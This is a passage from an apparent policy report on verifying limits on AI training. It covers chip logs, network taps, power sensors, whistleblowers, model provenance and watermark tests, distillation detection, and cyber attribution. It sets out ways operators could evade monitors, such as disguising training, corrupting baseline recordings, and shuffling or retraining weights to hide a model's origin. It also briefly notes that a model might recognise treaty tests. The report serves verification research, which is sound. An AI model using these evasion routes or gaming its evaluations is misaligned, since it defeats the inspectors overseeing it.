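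### Checking what known chips have done

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. A manufacturer can build a secret key into each chip and set the chip to start only with approved system software. That software would log the code and data the chip ran and sign the log with the key. Inspectors could check the signature to confirm that the log came from that chip and that nobody had edited it. In principle, they could use these logs to check whether the declarations for every declared cluster are true and complete, and whether the computing complied with the treaty.

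Securing chips against tampering is difficult because the state under inspection controls the building and may also control the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues point out that hardware security has a mixed record even against much weaker attackers. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Companies often can't repair such flaws once they have sold the chip, and replacing 4 million processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

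A network tap avoids the need to trust the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a tap on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The tap would compute hashes of all the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the company would have to keep the data. Later, inspectors would pick hashes at random, and the company would submit the matching data to a protected facility that checks it against the declared work.

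Random checks are efficient. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in *k* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 percent, chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out of the building over the cables, but it would not detect the computation itself, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk. Nobody has built the device yet, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but according to Baker and colleagues, the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware.

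Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run. The company would save the model's weights at regular intervals and record which data it used in between. Inspectors would choose an interval at random, load the weights from its start, repeat the training steps and check whether the result approximately matched the weights saved at its end. If a tenth of the intervals were false, 30 checks would find at least one about 96 percent of the time. This method requires computers that both sides trust, and further tests to catch a company that fabricates a plausible series of weights without doing the training. Even a perfect match would only confirm that the declared run took place, and would not reveal another run that the company never declared.

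Inspectors could look for an undeclared training run by measuring power. Training repeatedly updates the model's weights, so it draws current in a different pattern from inference, the everyday running of a finished model. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly flags other work as training. Researchers have since tested such methods three times.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used sensors already built into nine types of chip to identify training with 98 percent accuracy, but detection fell to 43 percent against one type of disguise. An operator might also falsify readings from built-in sensors, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current of one chip from outside. Its detection program reached 97 percent accuracy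 on models it had not encountered before. A disguise reduced detection to between 48 and 88 percent, but adding a test for weight updates raised it to at least 98 percent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether a chip is doing its declared work, rather than whether it is training. Kimpson recorded a chip's current while it did permitted work, then had a program flag anything that looked different, without needing examples of cheating. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

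These impressive results come from a small model on a single chip. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if every chip in a cluster of 40,000 produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 4,500 an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips departing from the declared work at the same time. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without showing any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and occasionally test the monitor by running their own training. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, since the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI.

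Inspectors can combine all these measurements in an account of chip time, much like the IAEA's balance of nuclear material:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in the period − chip-hours needed for the verified work.

The largest data centres need the most accurate accounts, because the same percentage of unexplained chip-hours represents more computing at a larger site. Suppose inspectors can account for 95 percent of the chip-hours. At a site with 40,000 chips, the missing 5 percent is equivalent to 2,000 chips, which could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, a quarter of the limit in the sample case. At a site with 200,000 chips, it is equivalent to 10,000 chips, which could exceed the limit in less than ten months.

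These methods can't show that a truthfully declared model is safe enough to comply with the treaty. Inspectors would have to run the treaty's tests on the model, its data and its code to establish that, and the model might recognise the tests.

### Asking the people who were there

Large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, not including the Microsoft staff who supplied the computers, and 1,254 in Google's Gemini paper. A government that wants to hide a run has to keep most of a group that size quiet.

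A whistleblower programme can make undeclared computing harder to hide. Employees can only report a false declaration if they know what their employer declared, so Baker and colleagues would let them read the relevant parts in confidence. Staff would also meet inspectors in person at regular intervals, so that a meeting wouldn't show managers who had reported something. Rewards also help. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For employees who fear their own government, Scher suggests asylum that covers their families.

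Inspectors can interview employees without waiting for one to come forward. They would ask several employees the same narrow questions separately, then compare the answers with one another and with the company's records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. An intelligence agency can also recruit informants or intercept messages without the other state's consent, but it may be unwilling to share the results.

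Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect whistleblowers because states would only sign such a strict agreement if concern about AI were widespread. This is more plausible for a company with hundreds of engineers than for a secret state project, which could choose a few people who don't share the concern and watch them closely. Automation also weakens these methods, because a project that replaces engineers with AI systems has fewer people who could talk.

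### What inspectors could use today

| Method | What it helps to establish | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power-company data | Where large sites are | Usable now, but weak below about 10 megawatts |
| Chip counts and registers | Where the chips are and who owns them | Counts usable now; a full register needs engineering work |
| Signed workload records | What each chip ran | Needs research and probably new chips |
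| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared work | At the design stage |
| Re-running part of a computation | Whether a declared run happened as described | Basic method exists; needs trusted computers and protection against fabricated records |
| Power sensors | Whether chips did undeclared work | Tested on single chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any of the four claims | Usable now, with unpredictable results |

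Baker and colleagues organise the main methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer groups similar methods and, if fully developed, could check all four claims on its own. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a determined state can evade them. They conclude that states could eventually have all six layers, but that a violator could probably defeat the three technical ones until research has advanced considerably.

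Harack and colleagues reach a similar view from harsher assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and secret military uses of AI that inspectors must check without exposing. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This would include installing special verification hardware and building a data centre that both sides have checked and trust.

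Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work differently. They treat known chips as one problem and split the search for unknown chips into two, one for new chips leaving the factory and one for existing chips in hidden sites. Of the three problems, they are most confident about known chips because inspectors can always cut the power, though that doesn't help much with verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require switching chips off wherever inspectors can't verify what they are doing. This reliably prevents a violation, but it also stops permitted work, and governments will resist it if their economies depend on those chips. Still, having this option means states need not wait for perfect sensors. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so a treaty could begin with resident inspectors and add devices as engineers prove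 them.

### Why the weakest check matters most

Suppose inspectors have three methods for finding undeclared work on known clusters, and each catches 60 percent of breaches. If the methods fail independently, the probability that a breach escapes all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so together they catch 93.6 percent. Combining imperfect methods therefore helps, but the gain depends on independence. If all three rely on the same company's records, one set of forged records could defeat them all, and together they might catch only 60 percent.

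Suppose inspectors have a 93.6 percent chance of detecting a false declaration, rule-breaking in declared work or undeclared work on a known cluster, but only a 30 percent chance of detecting a hidden cluster. The average is about 78 percent, but a violator who understands the system will build a hidden cluster and face a 30 percent chance of detection. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the whole regime as roughly as strong as its weakest part.

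Adding a fourth method with a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation in known clusters would raise the combined chance of detection there from 93.6 to 97.4 percent, but it wouldn't help detect this violator. An equally effective method for hidden clusters would raise the chance of detection from 30 to 72 percent if it were independent of the existing methods. Koopmanschap and Barten identify detection of hidden sites as the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. They still don't recommend spending all research money on hidden sites, because progress on monitoring known chips may be easier.

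The weakest-part rule is only approximate because it assumes that the violator can choose freely, and a state with no spare chips may find a hidden cluster too expensive. Baker and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, in which a violator splits the work between declared and hidden clusters, keeping each share below the size that inspectors look for. They suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the treaty's limit.

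### Why research limits are harder to check

Methods for finding large clusters don't help when the forbidden activity needs only a few chips. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations. Satellites can reliably help to find only clusters at least 1,250 times that size. The limit in the sample case is 10²⁶ operations, which is 100,000 times as many. Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters of around eight chips.

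Inspectors would also have to judge what the work was about. A power sensor may distinguish training from inference, but not a permitted experiment from a forbidden one. And AI systems increasingly help with research by reasoning about ideas and writing code, which looks like ordinary inference in sensor data. Inspectors would need to examine the work itself, probably with automated tools that read a company's code or its models' outputs and report only possible violations. They would then have to make sure that the tools had covered everything and that nobody had tricked the tools.

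Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually want a large cluster, either to test its methods or to profit from them. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review all training on monitored clusters for previously unknown methods. A hidden team might still invent a method on eight chips, but it couldn't use it on any large cluster that inspectors were watching. This seems the most promising of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue, because it relies partly on hardware that inspectors can find. Testing new models could also help. If a model is much more capable than its predecessors despite limits on both compute and research, the improvement would need explaining, although it would not prove a breach by itself.

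Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the best ways to detect secret projects, and hidden data centres the greatest difficulty. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. That is few enough to interview, but interviews help only as long as the research needs people.

### The first sign in the sample case

State B's data centre draws about 40 megawatts, so it would be easy to see in satellite images. The power company's records would show heavy, steady use for 90 days. Neither the site nor its power use would be suspicious, because a data centre that runs a popular model for paying customers could look much the same.

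If inspectors had already installed power sensors, the first sign would probably be thousands of chips departing from their declared work at the same time. The treaty would have to require State B to declare all large-scale work on the cluster, since otherwise inspectors would have nothing to compare the measurements with. At 40 percent of peak speed, 40,000 chips need 72 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so an alarm in the first week would give inspectors about two months to ask questions before the run passed the limit. If nobody answered them, 40,000 × 90 × 24 = 86.4 million chip-hours would be unaccounted for after 90 days.

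Without sensors, the first sign would more likely come from a person. Technicians in State B know that the chips were busy but not what the customer computed, and the reseller in State C may know only what the invoices show. The company's engineers in State A know what they trained, where, and roughly how large the run was. If one of them reported it, inspectors could compare the account with the electricity records and the reseller's bills. A match would confirm that someone used the whole cluster for 90 days. Whether the run passed the limit also depends on how efficiently the chips ran, and inspectors would need the company's training records or the model itself to determine that.

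## Can an AI model or its outputs be traced to their origin?

A trained model is evidence of the computing that produced it. Investigators can compare it with other models to learn what its makers built it from. They can sometimes do this without the makers' help, because many companies publish their models' weights and most others let customers query their models. The meaning of a match depends on what the investigators compare.

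| Comparison | What investigators need | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Both sets of weights, or a fingerprint registered earlier | The two models are the same |
| Patterns in weights | Both sets of weights | One model descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor |
| Answers to chosen questions | Full access to one model and the ability to query the other | The models probably share an ancestor |
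| Memory of training order | One model's training data in order, and the ability to query the other | The other model descends from that particular training run |
| Watermark | The developer's secret key | A certain model or service produced the text or image |
| Familiarity with another model's answers | The suspect's word probabilities, an earlier version of it, and answers from the other model | The suspect learned from those answers |

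Researchers describe the accuracy of such tests with two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of related pairs of models that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it flags by mistake.

### Comparing weights

Investigators can easily prove that two files of model weights are identical by comparing their hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and companies routinely fine-tune finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Investigators therefore need tests that still work after fine-tuning.

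*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained from separate random starting points. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. Because training starts from random numbers, unit 500 in one model should resemble unit 500 in a separately trained model only by chance, but a fine-tuned copy keeps the original order. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units sit in the same positions more often than expected by chance. It produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the models had started separately. Investigators can set the false positive rate in advance by choosing how small the p-value must be.

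Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. The test flagged all 69 related pairs, even though one of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

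A company could defeat this test by copying a model and then shuffling its units, which wouldn't make the model perform any worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that first aligns the units of the two models by their activity. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results behaved like p-values across the 141 unrelated pairs and were close to zero for every related pair, even after the researchers retrained whole layers as an evader might. Both tests check only whether two models share a random starting point. They treat two models as unrelated if separate teams trained them on identical data, or if one learned from the other's answers.

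Simpler scores are less trustworthy. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, mainly because statistics of the two models' layers had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied it. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, later tested this type of score on more than 110 pairs of models. Models with a common base scored high, but the scores of independently trained models overlapped with those of models from the same series, including around a cut-off of 0.92. This overlap doesn't clear Huawei, but it means that a high score of this kind is not enough to establish copying.

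### Questioning a model whose weights are secret

Tests that rely only on a model's answers are less reliable than tests on its weights, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), because answers vary from one attempt to the next. One of the better methods looks for shared mistakes. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the original model, kept 40 that it consistently got wrong in an unusual way, and asked the suspect model the same 40. In one example, a fine-tuned descendant of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B chose the original's answer 39 times, while an unrelated model, also made by Alibaba, chose it 10 times.

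Across 770 pairs of public models, the test flagged 87.8 percent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Four earlier methods flagged between 7 and 19 percent. The gap was largely due to formatting. When Zhang and colleagues sent every model plain text instead of the usual mixture of chat templates and plain text, the best earlier method flagged 82 percent and theirs flagged 90 percent.

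A false positive rate of 1 percent is too high for a broad search, because investigators who compared a suspect model with 1,000 unrelated ones should expect about ten false matches. The rate is also a rough estimate, since 1 percent of the study's 672 unrelated pairs is fewer than seven pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not test companies that try to evade the questions, and they warn against basing attribution on the score alone.

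Shared training data can also produce a false match. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that independent models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. Fine-tuning can also cause tests to miss a real match. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compares a model's true descendants with decoys from a different ancestor, after further training on the same new text. Existing tests largely tracked the similarity of the training text rather than descent, so a company could hide a model's origin by continuing to train it on very different material, such as computer code.

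Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid both problems by testing for the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle their data, and models remember recent examples slightly better than old ones. A descendant of the original model should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to texts that came late in the original's training. An independent model might have learned from exactly the same texts, but it would have no reason to reflect that order. The test statistic is

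the rank correlation between the probability the suspect gives each text and that text's position in the original training.

For unrelated models, the correlation should be zero, with an expected error of about 1/√*n* for *n* texts. With a million texts, that error is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten times as large.

The researchers tested 41 fine-tuned models, and in all but six cases the p-value was around one in 100 million or less. Three of the models that the test came closest to missing had lost much of their quality. The test also strongly indicated that the makers of a widely used research model had trained it on a version of a dataset with duplicates, although they had reported using the version without them. An international inspector would want to check a company's declaration in this way.

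The drawback is that someone has to supply the original training order, which companies guard closely. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

Tracing text without access to the model that wrote it is harder. One version of the training-order test needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a suspicious email or social media post contains. In another version, the tester repeats the last part of the original model's training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from a model of 7 billion parameters (weights), the typical p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher.

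### Watermarks

A developer can make tracing easier by adding a watermark. In a common design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. Ordinary text should contain about half, so for *n* words

*z* = (favoured words − *n*/2) ÷ √(*n*/4)

measures how unusual the count is. If 140 of 200 words come from the favoured half, *z* is about 5.7, which ordinary text would reach less than once in ten million tries. Image generators can hide a comparable pattern in the pixels.

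The key holder can therefore make false positives extremely rare, but the true positive rate depends on whether anyone has removed the mark. Rewriting the text weakens the mark, and Kuditipudi and colleagues note that fine-tuning often destroys a watermark in the model itself. Someone who has the weights can also generate text without applying the watermark. Zhang and colleagues note that watermarking only works for models that the developer marked beforehand. Watermarks could help trace misuse of a law-abiding company's service, but a company that hides a training run has no reason to mark the result.

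### Detecting that one model learned from another

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so comparing weights cannot reveal it. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, check whether the student has become better at predicting the teacher's answers than an earlier version of the student was. For each answer they calculate

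score = average log-probability under the student − average log-probability under the earlier version.

They repeat this for several possible teachers and look for one that clearly stands out. The earlier version matters because any model can easily predict some answers.

When the true teacher was among the candidates, the method identified it for all 19 small models that the researchers had distilled themselves and for all seven public models known to be distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder. The method detected distillation in 13 of the 19 models and six of the seven. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the method made no false identifications if they had calibrated it on other students of the same teacher. Without that calibration, it wrongly identified a candidate as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. Real investigators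 often couldn't calibrate it this way, because they wouldn't know the teacher in advance.

Hidden reasoning is a more serious obstacle. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models.

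Other methods require different access to the models. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the comparison. The suspect model answers questions, and the teacher's owner checks whether the teacher assigns those answers a higher probability than answers from unrelated models. This suits a company that has full access to its own model but can only query its competitor's. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, uses two groups of specially trained models, one distilled and one independent, to learn the characteristics of each. The two groups did not overlap, but an investigator would have to train all those models first.

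Investigators may also be able to identify which questions a student model was trained on. The method in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) scored a question from the training set higher than one from outside it about 86 percent of the time on one dataset. That is too unreliable to establish that any single question was used, but the teacher model's owner could search its customer records for a large batch of questions that probably were.

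### The distillation accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six China-based companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions and hide who was making the requests. The advisory also alleges that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The White House had made a similar accusation in an April memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

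Distillation does not violate any treaty. The agencies call it a legitimate technique but object to how the companies used it, including their breaches of the American companies' terms of use. The case still illustrates a problem that a joint body would face, which is that outsiders have to decide whether to believe one government's claim that companies in another country trained models in a forbidden way.

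The agencies published a detailed accusation but little evidence for it. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models, dates and capabilities, but include no account records, query logs or test results. Some of the dates cannot be right. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and R1 first came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and put the end date too early, but an outside reader can't tell whether the error is that minor.

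China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Defending the technique as normal does not deny that distillation happened. DeepSeek had been more specific in a 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, saying that it had not intentionally included OpenAI's outputs in its base model's training data, but that some of the web pages it used contained many answers from OpenAI models.

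Outside experts can test part of this because several of the accused companies publish their weights. Rawat and colleagues ran such a test on R1 before the advisory came out. OpenAI's o1 and an Alibaba model, QwQ-32B-Preview, ranked near the top of the possible teachers, and R1 showed traces of o1's habit of using unusual characters. The researchers call these results preliminary and not enough for a definitive conclusion. One of them works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research, but they published their code so others can repeat the test.

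Even a clear match would leave most of the accusation unproven. DeepSeek's explanation about web pages could account for some similarity. A match would also be weak evidence of scale, because in one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments the true teacher was identifiable after the student had trained on only 32 examples. The agencies allege distillation involving billions of tokens and describe it as the core of the companies' strategy. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures do not show how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation. The best evidence of scale would be the American companies' records of accounts and requests, which outsiders cannot inspect.

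### Registering models in advance

Most of these tests need something reliable to compare the suspect with, which a model registry could provide. Harack and colleagues propose a database that would record each model's fingerprint, creator, test results and total training compute, including the compute used for any earlier models it was built from. Counting the earlier models' compute would matter for distillation, where a student model can be trained with little compute only because its teacher used a lot.

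If the fingerprint is a simple hash, a company could prevent a match by fine-tuning the model slightly. A registry would be much more useful if companies also deposited a sealed copy of the weights, or the training order of a random sample of their data. Inspectors could then run the tests of Zhu or Kuditipudi and colleagues on any model that appeared later.

Harack and colleagues also propose a test of which model a chip is running. An inspector would send a surprise problem that the chip could solve within about 50 milliseconds only if the registered model were already in its memory. Loading the model would take seconds, so a chip running something else would answer too late. Challenging every declared chip at once would prevent one from answering for another. Chips could also keep a timestamped list of every model loaded onto them. Researchers still have to design a suitable problem, so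 the error rates are unknown.

### Matching a model to the run in the sample case

Suppose the company in State A starts selling a new model a few months after the undeclared run. Customers can query the model, but its weights are secret and nobody has registered it. The investigators have no copy of what the run in State B produced, so they have nothing to compare the model with.

If the company says that it merely fine-tuned a public model, which takes little computing, investigators can still test that explanation by comparing the two models. With the weights, the second test of Zhu and colleagues should show clearly whether the models are related. With queries alone, the method of Zhang and colleagues misses about one real relationship in eight, so the lack of a match would cast doubt on the explanation without disproving it. This difference is a good reason for a treaty to require companies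 to submit weights for a confidential comparison.

To link the model to the run itself, investigators would need something that the run left behind. This could be a half-trained copy of the weights, perhaps on a disk in State B. The weight tests could show that this copy and the finished model are related, but not which came first, so someone who had stolen the finished model could alter it and pass it off as an earlier copy. The chain of custody would therefore matter as much as the statistics. Alternatively, an engineer in State A could hand over a sample of the training data in the order the run used it. A million short texts would fit on a memory stick, and investigators could then test the model by querying it.

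A match would not show that the run passed the treaty's limit of 10²⁶ operations. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a standard estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Investigators can determine a model's number of parameters from its weights, but not the number of tokens it was trained on. A model with 500 billion parameters would pass the limit after training on about 33 trillion tokens. If the company claimed to have used 25 trillion, investigators would need its data records to disprove the claim.

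The weights also contain no trace of where the chips were. The same code and data would produce practically the same model in State B as anywhere else, so investigators would have to work out the location from the data centre's records and the people who used it.

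## How do investigators get from a machine to the people who used it?

Records from State B's data centre may show that one customer used 40,000 chips for 90 days, but the name on the account is the reseller's. Cyber investigators often face a similar problem. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study of 19 well-known cyber incidents, distinguishes between finding the machines behind an intrusion, the people who launched it and the adversary ultimately responsible. Hackers can route attacks through computers they have broken into, so an investigator who stops at the machines may accuse another victim.

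### How cyber investigators link attacks to an operator

One attack rarely reveals who carried it out. Investigators compare many attacks, group those that share unusual features and give the presumed attacker a label such as APT28. Securelist's *‘Unpacking’ technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace*, published by the security company Kaspersky, describes the main features they compare:

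- Tools: if the same privately written malware turns up in two attacks, the same group probably carried out both.
- Infrastructure: attackers need servers and domain names to send commands and receive stolen data. Two attacks that use one server at the same time probably share an operator. Even when the servers differ, a group may keep using the same seller and the same settings.
- Procedures: large groups often give their members fixed routines so that one can fill in for another. The same commands in the same order can therefore identify a group.

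Timing helps too. Malware often contains the time when someone compiled it, and enough of these timestamps can reveal the attackers' working hours.

A theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows how evidence from one attack can help identify who carried out another. In February 2016, hackers sent false payment instructions for $951 million and stole $81 million. Davis and colleagues report that the hackers' malware contained a file-wiping function that linked it to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The Sony attackers had carelessly used internet addresses connected to North Korean businesses. Investigators who looked only at the bank theft would have had little reason to suspect North Korea, since criminals had an obvious motive to rob a bank.

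Attackers know these methods and sometimes plant false clues. In April 2015, hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted ISIS propaganda on its social media accounts. Many people blamed ISIS, partly because the group had a plausible motive. By June, the security company FireEye had used the malware, infrastructure and timestamps to trace the attack to APT28, a group that investigators associate with Russia. Motive alone is weak evidence because an attacker can choose a target that makes someone else look guilty.

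Tools have also become less reliable evidence. Securelist reports that many attackers have switched from their own malware to free, open-source programs, and that related groups share tools. AI coding systems will probably make this worse. If two unrelated groups write malware with the same model, similarities in their code may come from the model rather than a common author. Investigators would then have to rely more on infrastructure, procedures and payments.

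Private security companies can often establish that the hacking group APT28 carried out an attack, but they can seldom identify its members. They can't follow the payments, because they have no power to demand records from banks or server companies. Police can demand these records, but only in their own country.

### Why standing investigators have an advantage

Davis and colleagues argue that investigators need to follow the same attackers for years and keep the evidence in a shared database, because attackers reuse code and servers. If a new team forms after each attack and then dissolves, the next one has to rebuild this knowledge. Separate teams also describe the same attackers differently. One US government report listed nearly 50 names for Russian military and intelligence hackers, and the names used by different companies may cover sets of attacks that only partly overlap.

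The argument is plausible, but the study doesn't compare how often standing and temporary teams get the answer right. Microsoft also paid for the study, which proposes a standing organisation without government members. Cases such as the Bangladesh theft are better evidence, since the crucial comparison there was with an attack more than a year earlier on another continent.

A shared database also has risks. According to Securelist, attributing a tool to the wrong group can distort later investigations for years. Attackers who get access to the database can also learn which habits gave them away. A joint body would therefore have to keep some of its database secret, record how confident it was in each entry and correct old entries when new evidence arrived.

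The database might be even more useful for AI than for cyber attacks. A company that hides one training run will probably train more models later. It is likely to reuse its code, its staff and perhaps its reseller, which an investigator who has seen the earlier records could recognise.

### The system, the unit and the commander

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (October 2026), Malik, Nayak and colleagues set out the Tripartite Attribution Framework, a three-level test for attributing cyber operations by autonomous systems. A finding at one level does not imply a finding at another.

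1. Technical attribution requires forensic evidence that a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation. Several independent traces have to agree, and no single trace is enough.
2. Operational attribution requires a documented record of authorisation that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system.
3. Command attribution requires evidence that the commander knew, or ought to have known, what sort of things the system would do, and did not take reasonable steps to stop anyone from using it unlawfully. This test comes from the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court.

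Malik and colleagues applied the framework to three operations and gave these results:

| Operation | System | Deploying unit | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges (2010) | Strong | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion of damage in 65 countries (2017) | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon, a long intrusion into US infrastructure (2024) | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

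The evidence that Russia was behind NotPetya included a password-stealing routine, disk-wiping code from the same group's earlier operations, and infrastructure that overlapped with a 2016 intrusion into the World Anti-Doping Agency. The Volt Typhoon hackers left fewer distinctive traces because they used tools already on their victims' computers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA still attributed the campaign to China.

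Malik and colleagues' conclusions don't match their results. They write that legal attribution is eventually resolvable in two of the three cases, but by their own assessment none of the cases meets the second or third level. They may mean that more evidence could resolve it, but they don't identify the two cases or explain what would resolve them.

The second level is also too strict, because it accepts only one type of evidence. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over NotPetya and other attacks, naming the officers and their unit. The indictment doesn't prove their guilt, but it shows that investigators can identify a unit without publishing its orders. Under the framework, a government could prevent a finding indefinitely by keeping the authorisation secret or never writing it down. Investigators should be able to combine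 witnesses, messages, login records and payments, much as the OPCW's team did to identify the base and unit of the helicopter in the Kafr Zeita case.

The test at the first level calls for more than technical evidence can usually provide. Code and servers may connect an attack to a group, but investigators must separately establish whether a state controls that group. The third level is designed for criminal trials of individuals. A joint body could find that a company's undeclared run broke a treaty without showing that any particular executive was guilty of a crime.

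These three cases also provide little evidence about AI agents. Stuxnet and NotPetya spread automatically by following instructions that people had written in advance, so neither shows how investigators would trace a system that chose its own actions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by several of the same researchers, examines eleven operations and finds that technical attribution is comparatively strong, while accountability for the people who ran the operations is almost absent. That finding is consistent with the smaller set of cases, but it is not independent confirmation.

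For an undeclared training run, investigators would need to identify the chips and the model, then the team that started the run, then the managers who approved it. They should keep these findings separate because each depends on different records. If they establish only the first, they should report it without guessing at the others.

### Customer and chip records

A large training run is harder to pay for anonymously than a cyber attack. A hacker may need only a few cheap servers. The run in the sample case used 86.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $173 million if the reseller charged $2 an hour. Somebody had to approve that payment, and at least one bank had to process it. The run also left records with several organisations:

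| Record | Who would hold it | What it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and deliveries | Chip seller and data centre owner | Who owned the chips and where they were |
| Rental contract and allocation of chips | Data centre owner and reseller | Which chips the reseller rented, and when |
| Identity checks and invoices | Reseller | Who the customer claimed to be |
| Bank transfers | Banks | Who supplied the money |
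| Login addresses, times and access keys | Reseller or data centre owner | Which people or offices controlled the chips |
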